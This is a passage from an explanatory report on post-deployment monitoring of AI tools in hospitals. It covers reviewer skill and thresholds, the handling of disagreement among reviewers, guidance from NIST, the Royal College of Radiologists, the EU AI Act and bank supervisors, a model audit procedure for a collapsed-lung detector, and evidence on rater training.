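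Accuracy can be just as misleading. If 10% of outputs are faulty, B is right 91% of the time and A 84%, although they are equally skilled. B does better because most outputs are sound and B flags fewer of them. Software can also shift people's thresholds, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations based on performance and reliance fail to detect this. In its comparison, recommendation-driven aids shifted people's thresholds, while people using hypothesis-driven aids had thresholds similar to those of people without AI.

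Whether A or B has the better threshold depends on how common faults are and how much each kind of error costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. The number of extra false flags that a reviewer implicitly accepts to catch one more fault is

[(1 − P) / P] / e^(c × d′)

where P is the share of outputs that are faulty. With P at 10%, A accepts nine extra false flags and B about 3.4. This is the same trade-off that a committee makes when it chooses a tool's threshold, so the hospital can give reviewers the committee's limit. C also accepts nine, which confirms that C's threshold is not the problem.

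A and B may weigh the errors the same way but disagree about how common faults are. If B believed that only 4% of outputs were faulty, the same cutoff would imply that B, like A, accepted about nine false flags for each extra fault caught. The hospital should therefore ask both reviewers how common they think faults are, and tell them the real figure, before asking them to debate how to weigh the errors.

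These calculations need many cases with known answers. With 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs, the margin of error on each d′ is about ±0.4, which is small enough to distinguish A from C. With 20 of each, the margins are ±0.8 or more, and the gap between A and C could be due to chance. The formula also gives no finite d′ if a reviewer catches every fault or flags no sound output. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) handles this by replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials.

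The two curves may also differ in width, in which case d′ changes even when a reviewer only moves the cutoff. The analyst can check for this by asking reviewers to score each output from 1 (surely sound) to 5 (surely faulty), which gives several cutoffs per person.

### Skill and threshold among radiologists

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated skill from threshold without knowing the right answer for every patient. Their main sample contained about 4.7 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, read by 3,199 radiologists between 1999 and 2015. The X-rays generally went to whoever was on call, so radiologists working at the same site and time read X-rays from similar patients.

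For each radiologist, Chan and colleagues calculated how many patients received a pneumonia diagnosis and how many were missed, meaning they went home without a diagnosis but received one within the next ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%.

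If all the radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. An extra diagnosis is either right, which prevents a miss, or wrong, which leaves the number of misses unchanged. But radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, with about 29 additional misses for every 100 additional diagnoses, which differences in threshold alone cannot explain. The pattern also held at 44 sites where patients' ages were especially well balanced between radiologists.

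A hospital can apply the same reasoning to people who review an AI tool's outputs if it assigns the outputs at random and eventually learns about faults in those the reviewers passed. It does not need to know which flags were right. Among 1,000 outputs with 100 faults, Reviewer A would flag 228 outputs and miss 16 faults, while Reviewer C would flag 348 and miss 31. C flags more outputs than A and misses more faults, so C must be less skilled. Reviewer B would flag 132 and miss 31, and the hospital cannot tell from these counts alone whether B differs from A in skill or only in threshold.

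Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist has a level of skill and a view of how much worse a miss is than a false diagnosis. On average, the radiologists behaved as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad. They estimate that giving every radiologist the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same view of how much worse a miss is would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on misses.

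In this model, a uniform threshold can also do harm. When misses are serious, a radiologist who finds it hard to tell pneumonia from other conditions is right to diagnose it in more patients. Making that radiologist use a more skilled colleague's threshold prevents some false diagnoses but causes more misses. Suppose the hospital told Reviewer C to flag no more outputs than Reviewer A. C would make 106 fewer false flags per 1,000 outputs but miss 14 more faults. If each missed fault is as bad as nine false flags, the rule does more harm than good.

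For the radiologists, the best single threshold was estimated to do almost no harm, so the study is better evidence that a uniform threshold would achieve little than that it would be dangerous. Adjusting each radiologist's threshold to their skill brought only a small gain. Combining the judgements of two radiologists closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis, although Chan and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because two radiologists may make some of the same mistakes. A uniform threshold did better than training only when society would weigh the errors very differently from how the radiologists did.

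In the model, "skill" also includes effort and how clearly a radiologist communicates with the treating doctor. "Preferences" also include mistaken beliefs about one's own skill, so an overconfident radiologist could look like one who cares less about missed diagnoses. The data leave out patients who went elsewhere for their second visit. A hospital that finds a difference in preferences should therefore talk to the radiologists before concluding that they hold different values.

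### Whether experience teaches people to monitor AI

Training helps only if the task can be learned. Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, and Klein, who had studied the skill of fire commanders, agreed that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for reliable warning signs to exist, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. People who pick stocks or forecast distant political events have no comparable signs to learn from.

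Some people who work with AI partly meet these conditions. A collapsed lung leaves visible signs on an X-ray, and a doctor who overrides a tool may learn from a later scan whether the override was right. But hospitals do not follow up every dismissed alert, and feedback is scarce when a disease is rare, as it was in the London breast screening trial.

A manager who interprets drift alarms has difficulty learning from experience, because alarms are infrequent and have many possible causes, and a software update can make the lessons of earlier alarms obsolete. Someone who grades the severity of incidents may never receive feedback, because no later event shows whether "serious" was the right grade.

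People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunches that they were about to develop typhoid. He did not wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A manager who suspends an AI tool at every alarm could make a similar mistake. The suspended tool produces no more errors, and the manager might take this as proof that the alarm was real.

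Skill in one task does not guarantee skill in a related one. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking money owed but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. It may help explain why older radiologists in the veterans' study were more skilled at diagnosing pneumonia, while Yu and colleagues found that experience did not predict who benefits from AI. Judging when to trust software is a different skill from reading X-rays, and most radiologists have had far less practice at it.

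A hospital therefore shouldn't settle a dispute over an alarm by deferring to whoever sounds most certain. Confidence often reflects how well the evidence fits together, even when the evidence is poor. For tasks that have a right answer, the hospital can help reviewers learn by mixing in outputs with known faults and telling them the answers the same day. For tasks without one, practice may only make reviewers more confident, so a written rule is a better way to make their decisions consistent. Monitors also need some active work, since people tend to become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

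### When the disagreement is about values

Some disagreements remain even after reviewers have full information, repeated readings and an agreed threshold. The hospital can test whether values explain them by asking reviewers to assume the same outcomes. For example, it might ask them to assume that a chatbot's blunt safety warning will lead 5 more users in 1,000 to seek urgent help and 50 more to abandon the conversation, and then ask whether the chatbot should give the warning. Reviewers who still disagree are weighing the outcomes differently, while those who now agree had been making different predictions.

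The interviews with the psychiatrists suggested different clinical philosophies, but interviews after the event are weak evidence because, as Kahneman and Klein note, people often cannot say accurately why they made a decision. A philosophy can also include predictions, such as that a cold reply stops people seeking help, which a study of users could test. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance, so a sincere and coherent view about suicidal users may still rest on a poor prediction.

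Jafari and colleagues argue for preserving disagreements that reflect real differences in values. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 out of 5 and another gives it 2, the average is 3, which neither thinks is right. Averaging also hides the reason for the lower score, which may concern a group of patients that only one rater had in mind. Jafari and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters' demographic backgrounds predicted their disagreements about safety, so a majority vote could systematically exclude some people's concerns.

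An institution owes similar patients similar treatment, even when its reviewers disagree and each has a defensible position. If two clinics in one hospital use the same chatbot, and one reviewer allows it to answer messages about self-harm while another blocks it, two patients with the same problem get different care because their clinics were assigned different reviewers. The patients did not choose between the reviewers' approaches and probably do not know that they differ.

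If the hospital wants to compare two policies, it should assign them deliberately and measure the results. Leaving decision-makers to disagree could be defended on the grounds that a uniform rule spreads any mistake to everybody, while varied practice allows comparison. But when the policy depends on who is on the rota, the comparison is poor because the clinics also differ in their patients and staff.

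The two sides are partly talking about different things. The argument for preserving disagreement concerns the judgements that an institution collects, and the argument for equal treatment concerns what it does to patients. A hospital can keep every reviewer's judgement and still apply one rule, provided that it keeps a proper record of dissent. An entry might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
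| Question and evidence | May the chatbot answer patients on the waiting list? All reviewers saw the same 50 replies. |
| Verdicts before discussion | Two yes, one no |
| Reason for dissent | The replies do not state that they come from an AI. The dissenter thinks patients are entitled to know this (a value). |
| Prediction | Some isolated patients will mistake the chatbot for a therapist. |
| What would change the dissenter's mind | A survey showing that patients know what they are talking to |
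| Decision | Approve for all clinics. Every reviewer applies this rule until the review. |
| Review | In six months, or sooner if the prediction comes true |

The record preserves the dissenter's full view, the reason for it, and a prediction that others can check. Patients get the same treatment whichever reviewer is on duty. If a reviewer thinks a new case differs from those the rule was meant for, the reviewer should record the difference so that colleagues can apply the same exception to the next such patient. Otherwise, reviewers could reintroduce their own policies one exception at a time.

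A record is useful only if people are willing to disagree in it. Kahneman and Klein note that organisations gradually suppress doubts as they commit themselves to a plan. To counter this, they recommend a "premortem", in which the team imagines that the plan has already failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. The leader reads out a reason first, and then the others read out theirs. A hospital could hold a premortem before approving a chatbot and copy the objections into the record. If the record stays empty for a year while reviewers' independent scores differ widely, the reviewers are probably keeping their objections to themselves.

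## Writing the post-deployment procedure

A record of dissent lets a hospital apply one rule after its reviewers have disagreed. A written procedure settles more in advance: who judges the tool, which cases they judge, and what they must do when the results reach a specified level. Existing standards cover many of these points, but they mostly list tasks and leave each organisation to set the numbers. Two hospitals can therefore follow the same standard and make opposite decisions about the same tool.

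### What practitioners told NIST

In April and May 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use. One was for federal agencies, one for outside specialists and the largest for members of NIST's AI consortium. Rao and colleagues combined the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers and sorted the material into six categories of monitoring. For a tool that looks for collapsed lungs, the categories might cover the following:

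- Functionality: how many collapsed lungs the tool misses
- Operations: whether its results arrive on time
- Human factors: whether doctors look at the results and understand them
- Security: whether an outsider could tamper with the images
- Compliance: whether staff use the tool only on patients its approval covers
- Large-scale impacts: whether it changes who gets treatment across a region

Participants repeatedly asked for guidance they could trust. One complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others wanted baselines for normal performance, and "deviation thresholds" at which someone would have to review or correct the system. They also asked who could act on a problem and said it was unclear what to do after detecting one. These comments show what specialists find missing, but not how often the gaps lead to inconsistent decisions.

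Rao and colleagues list variability in AI outputs as a barrier to monitoring, but not variability between the people who interpret the results. In their own study, two reviewers interpreted the comments by sorting them into overlapping categories. Rao and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, but their description of the method doesn't give a figure for how often the reviewers agreed.

Common thresholds are lacking partly because monitoring depends on how a tool is used. A rate of wrong flags that is acceptable in a tool for urgent X-rays could be intolerable in one that recommends surgery. This justifies different thresholds for different tools, but not for two managers monitoring the same tool in the same hospital.

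NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the playbook for its AI risk framework, has the same gap. It tells organisations to decide whether a system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed, to document how much risk they will tolerate, and to monitor for drift. Organisations may respond to a risk by avoiding, accepting, reducing or transferring it. After the same alarm, one manager could accept the risk and another could switch off the tool, and both would be following this advice. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

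### The Royal College's four steps

The Royal College of Radiologists gives more practical instructions in its guidance of March 2026. Each department names a person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. The department then follows four steps.

1. **Make an inventory of the AI tools in use.** British radiation rules have required one since October 2024 for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. It lists the company, the brand, the current version, and the years in which the department installed the tool and that version.
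2. **Define what to monitor.** The headings are people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether it handles all the relevant scans promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate).
3. **Set up data collection.** The department audits outputs against a reference standard, tracks how often the tool and its users disagree, and watches for changes in patients and scanners.
4. **Act when problems arise.** Staff report incidents, contact the supplier, discuss errors at learning meetings and share their findings with other hospitals.

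The hospital needs to record in its inventory the exact date it installed each new version of the tool and the date of each change to scanners or image-processing software. If the tool's flag rate doubles in May, staff can then check whether one of these changes came just before the increase, which they could not do if the installation were dated only "2026".

The College leaves the frequency of audits, the sample size and the thresholds for escalation to local governance meetings, which should take account of clinical risk and workload. Its guidance therefore standardises the steps more than the decisions. Suppose two hospitals follow the guidance. The first audits 100 X-rays and acts if the tool and the radiologists disagree on at least 8% of them, while the second audits 500 and acts if they disagree on at least 5%. If the true rate of disagreement has risen to 8% in both hospitals, the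 first has a 55% chance of acting and the second more than 99%.

This freedom is reasonable because a small hospital may not have 500 suitable X-rays, and the College does not want monitoring to use up the time that AI saves. But a department can still write down its own threshold before the audit begins. If it waits for the results before discussing how many disagreements are too many, the answer will depend on who attends the meeting.

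The guidance also does little to limit the influence of one person's judgement. Ideally, an expert settles conflicts between the tool and the report, as in the pneumothorax audit, but a single expert is enough. The guidance also does not require staff to write down their views before a learning meeting, where the first or most senior speaker may sway the others.

The College does more to give everyone the same facts. It wants suppliers to provide a model card, a summary of a tool's specifications that the Coalition for Health AI promotes in the United States. It also lists questions for suppliers, such as how they look for drift and whether they collect incidents from all their customers. If both reviewers know that a tool often misses findings in one part of the lung, they are less likely to disagree about whether a miss there is a new problem.

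### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the supplier and the organisation that uses them. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires the supplier to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its outputs and stop it. One competent person is usually enough for this oversight.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule settles disagreements in advance, because nobody may act on a match that only one person confirms. If two people work independently and each confirms 20% of false matches and 90% of true ones, requiring both to confirm a match reduces the share of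 false matches confirmed from 20% to 4%, but also reduces the share of true ones from 90% to 81%.

Under Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions. It remains free to organise its own staff. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, which has the same wording on oversight.

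According to Agent Liability EU's *The Act*, the article also requires the organisation to suspend use if monitoring reveals a risk within the meaning of Article 79. EU product law describes such a risk as one beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A manager who finds seven missed collapses in an audit still has to decide whether seven is reasonable, and a colleague may disagree. The law does not make these judgements more consistent, although it does specify what must follow from them.

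Article 72 requires the supplier to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The proposal that led to the 2026 amendments would have removed a uniform format for these plans, which would have given suppliers more flexibility and made it harder for a hospital to compare plans.

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed Articles 14 and 26 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

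Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, may already apply to suppliers of AI in certain regulated products, although the other high-risk rules for those products are on hold. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both articles as applying since 2 August 2026. It is unclear how this works in practice without the other rules, and suppliers should get legal advice before assuming that they can wait. A hospital can avoid the uncertainty by specifying in the purchase contract which monitoring data the supplier must send and how often.

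### What American bank supervisors expect

Banks have used statistical models for decades, and their supervisors have a well-developed vocabulary for checking them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. The central idea of the new guidance is "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made.

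The last condition is easy to overlook. A junior doctor may notice that an AI tool has got worse and have no stake in defending it, but lack the authority to have it switched off. The person who bought the tool may have that authority but not be independent. A hospital that wants effective challenge may need to give a reviewer more authority than their job normally carries.

The guidance also expects banks to compare a model's outputs with what later happened, and to consider adjusting or rebuilding the model if errors persist beyond the bank's own performance thresholds. If a model depends heavily on expert judgement, this comparison also helps show how good that judgement was. A hospital could check overrides in the same way, using the follow-up samples described earlier.

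Each bank sets its own thresholds, and the guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the previous version covered all banking organisations, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

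The revised interagency guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that advises the same customers. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on these newer systems. Until they issue more specific guidance, a bank has to write its own rules for the systems whose outputs are hardest to check.

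### Who decides, and at what point

| Standard | Who decides | On what measure | At what trigger | With what second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Radiologists | A named person who reports to the clinical director | Accuracy, disagreement between AI and staff, workflow | Each hospital's own | Ideally an expert, when the tool and the report conflict |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people whom the user organisation appoints | Operation of the system under the supplier's instructions | An unacceptable risk, with no number | Two people, for remote biometric identification only |
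| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The supplier | Performance data over the system's life | The supplier's own plan | None specified |
| Federal Reserve | People whom the bank makes responsible | Outputs compared with real outcomes | Each bank's own | Effective challenge by independent experts |
| NIST playbook | People whom the organisation makes responsible | Performance, benefits and risks | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Outside expertise where the organisation lacks its own |

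The column on triggers contains no numbers. The requirements for second reviews vary more, but only the European rule for biometric matches requires two people to confirm the same result. Effective challenge can improve a decision without showing how far two people would have differed. A challenger normally starts from someone else's analysis and looks for flaws in it, so they may accept a conclusion they would not have reached alone.

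### The part given to clinicians

Users of a medical AI tool could often be the first to notice that it has changed, but guidance seldom gives them a formal role in monitoring. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, testing or reporting on clinical decision support tools. Nine made no recommendations about involving healthcare practitioners. The other 23 mostly treated them as users, and only some also treated them as experts who could help design or test a tool.

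None of the 32 gave practitioners a role in monitoring after deployment, but only three made any recommendations about this stage. The review's searches ended in September 2024, so it does not cover the College's 2026 guidance. That guidance involves clinical teams throughout, so the gap has narrowed, at least in British radiology.

One of the 32 frameworks, DECIDE-AI, comes close to measuring differences between users. Researchers using it in small clinical trials are meant to report how often practitioners agreed with the system and how often they changed their minds after seeing its output. A hospital could collect the same figures after deployment and break them down by user. Evans and colleagues also report that the FDA recommends considering the combined performance of the person and the AI. An accurate tool would do poorly on that measure if half the department ignored it.

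Evans and colleagues warn that extra reporting channels could overload clinicians, and that someone has to make sure the supplier acts on what they report. Participants in the NIST workshops had a similar concern about pop-up surveys, because most users ignore them and unhappy users answer. Having two clinicians review a fixed sample in protected time means more work for a few people but less for everyone else, and the feedback does not depend on who feels like complaining.

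### A model procedure for one tool

The procedure below is for a tool that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It assumes an invented hospital where, in shadow mode, 15% of the flags were wrong and 1% of the X-rays without a flag showed a collapse. Parts marked "Proposed" do not come from any of the standards above.

| Part | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | A named lead decides, or a named deputy when the lead is away. The lead reports to the clinical director. | Royal College of Radiologists; deputy proposed |
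| Change log | The lead records the date of every change to the tool, the scanners and the image-processing software. | Royal College of Radiologists for the tool's version; exact dates and other equipment proposed |
| Fixed sample | Every three months, a computer randomly selects 100 X-rays that the tool flagged and 300 that it did not. It adds 40 from the previous audit, unmarked. Nobody may swap any of them. | Proposed |
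| Two independent reviews | Two radiologists read all 440 in random order, without seeing the tool's output, the original report or each other's answers. Each records "collapse" or "no collapse" before any discussion. At least one had no part in choosing the tool. | Independence from the Federal Reserve; the rest proposed |
| Adjudication | Within five working days, a third radiologist settles every disagreement, also without seeing the tool's output. The first two answers stay on file. | Expert review from the Royal College of Radiologists; hidden outputs and deadline proposed |
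| Triggers | The lead compares the settled results with the triggers below. The lead may do more than the required action but not less. | Local thresholds from the Royal College of Radiologists; numbers and actions proposed |
| Log of reasons | For each decision, the lead records the date, the evidence, the action, the reasons and any dissent. | Documentation from the Federal Reserve and NIST; contents proposed |
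| Urgent suspension | The radiologist on duty switches off the tool at once if its output appears in the wrong patient's record, or if it may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The radiologist then calls the lead. No committee has to meet first. | Duty to suspend from Article 26; conditions and the duty radiologist's authority proposed |
| Fallback | While the tool is off, radiologists read emergency X-rays in the order they used before the hospital had it. | Non-AI alternatives from NIST; this arrangement proposed |
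| Restart | The lead and the deputy separately write "restart" or "keep off", with reasons, before they talk. The tool stays off unless both write "restart". | Proposed |

The triggers apply only to the 400 new X-rays. The 40 old ones show whether the reviewers' standards have changed since the last audit.

| Result | Required action |
|---|---|
| At least 23 wrong flags among the 100 | Within five working days, check the change log, question the supplier and have the same two radiologists review 100 more flags |
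| At least 7 missed collapses among the 300 | On the same day, warn all users not to take the absence of a flag as reassurance; then investigate within five working days |
| The same trigger crossed in two audits running | Suspend the tool |
| The two reviewers' own counts on opposite sides of a trigger | Treat the trigger as crossed until adjudication is complete |
| Any change to the tool, the scanners or the image-processing software | Run an extra audit on X-rays taken after the change |

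The fourth trigger concerns the reviewers more than the tool. Suppose the first reviewer counts 19 wrong flags and the second counts 26, and only the second count is high enough to open an investigation. The hospital then opens one, sends the disputed X-rays to the adjudicator and keeps all three counts. If this happens in several audits, the hospital should agree on what counts as a collapse before drawing conclusions about the tool.

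Suspension may also create a duty to report the incident to a regulator. The lead should check this the same day, but the radiologist can switch off the tool without waiting for the answer.

### Where the trigger numbers come from

For a sample of n X-rays and a normal error rate p, each trigger is the first whole number above

np + 2√[np(1 − p)]

The first term is the expected number of errors, and the second allows for about two standard deviations of random variation. For the flags, this is 15 + 7.1, which rounds up to a trigger of 23. For the missed collapses, it is 3 + 3.4, which rounds up to 7.

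| | Wrong flags | Missed collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rate | 15% of flags | 1% of X-rays without a flag |
| Chance that an unchanged tool crosses the trigger in one audit | 2% | 3% |
| A serious deterioration | 30% | 3% |
| Chance of detecting it in one audit | 95% | 80% |

In a year of four audits, an unchanged tool has about a 20% chance of crossing at least one trigger. That is acceptable when a crossing leads to an investigation, but it would be too high if each one led to suspension. The procedure therefore requires a second crossing before suspension. In any given pair of audits, this would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times for wrong flags and once in 900 for missed collapses. The urgent rule covers dangers that cannot wait three months.

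Audits will often miss smaller changes. If wrong flags rise from 15% to 20%, an audit's result has only about a one in four chance of crossing the trigger. A cumulative-sum chart of the daily flag rate can help between audits. Searching the reports for collapsed lungs that the tool did not flag would find more misses than a random sample of 300, but only those that a radiologist noticed.

A baseline that is too low can also cause needless investigations. If the shadow run happened to show 15% wrong flags when the true rate was 20%, about a quarter of audits would set off an investigation even if the tool had not changed. The lead should then use the results of several audits to correct the baseline, and record the reason. Without that evidence, raising a trigger just after the tool has crossed it would let the lead decide whether the tool passes.

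A bigger sample needs a different kind of trigger. With 10,000 flags, the formula would give 1,572, or 15.7%, and the hospital would investigate a change too small to matter. The trigger should instead be based on the harm the hospital is willing to accept, for example by using the approval committee's limit on false alarms for each extra case found.

The lead must also avoid calculating sensitivity directly from the sample, because flagged X-rays make up a far larger share of the sample than of ordinary work. A typical audit would find 85 correct flags and 3 missed collapses, which would give a sensitivity of 85/88, or 97%. But if the tool flags 5% of all X-rays, then 1,000 ordinary X-rays include 50 with a flag, of which 42.5 are correct on average, and 950 without, of which 9.5 show a collapse. The true sensitivity is therefore 42.5/52, or 82%. Two honest people could report different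 figures from the same audit, so the procedure should specify the formula as well as the sample.

### Adapting the procedure

The two reviewers have 880 X-rays to read between them each quarter. At a minute each, that takes nearly 15 hours, plus the adjudicator's time. A large hospital can probably spare the time for a tool that affects emergency care, but not for every tool it owns. The College recommends lighter monitoring of lower-risk tools. A hospital could audit those once a year, or use a single reviewer and have a second person check a random fifth of the cases. It should recalculate the triggers whenever it changes the sample.

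Some hospitals will not have enough cases. If a tool flags 5% of chest X-rays, a hospital that takes 500 a month would collect only about 75 flags in a quarter. It could pool its audit with other hospitals that use the same version of the tool, and the College's registry of AI tools can help it find them. The hospitals could also exchange reviewers, so that nobody judges a tool their own department chose. But pooled figures can hide a fault caused by one hospital's scanner, so each hospital should also keep its own counts.

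Fixed triggers can also distort the reviews. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. A reviewer who knows that the count has reached 22 may think harder before calling the next flag wrong. So the reviewers should not see a running total, and someone else should match their answers to the tool's outputs after both have finished.

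The strict suspension rule suits this tool because radiologists read every X-ray anyway. If the tool is switched off for a week, they lose some help, but patients still get a diagnosis. If suspending a tool could delay emergency care, as with one that moves urgent brain scans up the queue, the hospital could respond to two crossings with a temporary measure instead of automatic suspension, such as having a radiologist check the queue every 30 minutes. It should choose the measure before the first audit, while nobody knows whose decision it will overturn.

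The procedure covers only the accuracy of the tool. It would not detect that half the doctors have stopped opening the results, or that one doctor accepts every flag without looking at the X-ray. Detecting these problems requires a separate sample of final decisions, with its own triggers. A plausible procedure also might not make decisions more consistent, and a hospital can find out whether it does only by testing it.

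## Testing whether a procedure reduces disagreement

Common advice for making reviewers more consistent is to write clearer rules, train them, add a second reviewer or give everyone the same software. The evidence that these steps work is uneven, and most of it comes from judgements other than decisions about AI systems.

| Remedy | What the raters judged | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
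| Written rubric | Chatbot replies | Nothing |
| Rulebook refined on pilot cases | Failures of AI services | Nothing |
| Rater training | Job performance, surgical skill, capacity for work, quality of medical trials | Little or no training, in the better studies |
| Independent double review | Quality of medical trials | Experts' verdicts |
| Adjudication panel | Patients' outcomes in trials; grant applications | On-site staff; other panels |
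| Averaging | Chatbot replies | One rater, by calculation |
| Algorithmic aid | Apartment prices | Review without the aid |

None of these studies tested a procedure for monitoring an AI system after deployment. A hospital writing such a procedure has to draw on other fields, where the judgements may be easier or harder than its own.

### Rubrics and rulebooks

The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies had a detailed rubric but agreed poorly, while the engineers who classified AI failures had a rulebook and reached a kappa of 0.89. We can't tell from these results whether the rubric or the rulebook affected agreement, because nobody measured how well either group agreed without written rules. The gap may also reflect the tasks, since it is easier to look up why a server failed than to decide whether advice is good.

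Jafari and colleagues found that, of the 170 replies one psychiatrist (Rater A) scored 4 out of 5 for boundaries, another (Rater C) scored 163 as 2. A gap this regular suggests they were applying different rules, both of which the rubric's wording allowed. A pilot like the one Ranganathan and colleagues ran for their rulebook can reveal this problem before the main work starts. A hospital that runs a pilot should test the final version of its rules on cases that weren't used to write them, because rules written to settle particular disagreements will naturally produce agreement on the cases that prompted them.

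The gains from the points scale for drug reactions and the manual for melanoma studies are also uncertain, because neither evaluation had a comparison group.

### Training people to share a scale

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a common standard. The trainer explains what each score means, the raters score a practice case, and the trainer tells them which score was right and why. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined many experiments, mostly on ratings of job performance, and concluded that this training makes ratings more accurate. One of the largest gains was in how closely a rater's scores rose and fell with experts' scores.

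Accuracy here means how close a rater's scores are to scores that experts have agreed on. This definition suits a hospital with a settled standard for grading AI errors. If the hospital's experts disagree about the standard, training can only teach everyone the course leader's view.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. *Rater training*, an experiment on which parts of the training matter, criticises earlier studies for weak control groups, which make it easier to show an improvement. It found that repeated practice ratings made people more accurate. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*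 reports that the ICC rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after raters trained to assess doctors' teaching, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of practice.

da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, compared two levels of training on a task much like reviewing the evidence for an AI tool. Four doctoral students with no experience judged whether 56 medical trials had flaws that could distort their results. The researchers randomly chose two students for about eight hours of training with detailed instructions and practice articles. The other two heard the same one-hour lecture and received general reading. Two experienced reviewers supplied the reference verdicts.

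| Weighted kappa, lowest and highest across the questions | Minimal training | Intensive training |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two students | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Between the students' joint verdict and the experts' | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

The intensively trained students agreed almost perfectly with each other, but much less with the experts. One question was whether the people measuring patients' outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received. On this question, the students had a kappa of 1.00 with each other and 0.41 with the experts, although all four people had used the same instructions. If the researchers had measured only agreement between the students, they would have reported perfect agreement on this question.

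The trained pair came closer to the experts than the other pair on every question, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. Each group also had only one pair, so two unusually careful students in one pair could have produced some of the gap. Having the pairs read more trials would not have ruled this out.

### When training narrows the gaps but leaves the ICC unchanged

Swiss psychiatrists who assess claims for disability benefits estimate how much a person can still work, from 0% to 100%. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies of a structured way to make this estimate. Four psychiatrists rated each claimant, one after conducting an interview and three after watching it on video. In the first study, the psychiatrists had limited training and waited an average of more than a year before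 rating anyone. In the second, they had twice as many hours of training and waited about six weeks.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 30 | 40 |
| ICC for one psychiatrist (95% interval) | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.60) | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.59) |
| Typical variation between psychiatrists, in percentage points | 24.6 | 19.4 |
| Pairs of ratings no more than 25 points apart | 62% | 74% |

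The psychiatrists' ratings of the same person got closer, but the ICC barely changed. The published figures imply that the standard deviation between claimants also fell, from about 21 points to 17, which offset the effect of the closer ratings on the ICC. The last two rows of the table matter more to a claimant than the ICC does.

The improvement fell well short of what most psychiatrists wanted. In a survey, three-quarters of them said that two experts should differ by no more than 25 points. Meeting that standard in 95% of cases would require the typical variation to fall to about 9 points.

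Kunz and colleagues had planned a randomised trial, but changes in government rules prevented it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The second study also reused 15 videos from the first, chosen because the interviewers had followed the method well, and these may have been easier to rate. A later analysis, *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, found that few interviewers in the first study had followed their training, and that psychiatrists agreed more when the interviewer had done so. A hospital that trains its reviewers should therefore check whether they use what they learned.

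### Second reviewers and panels

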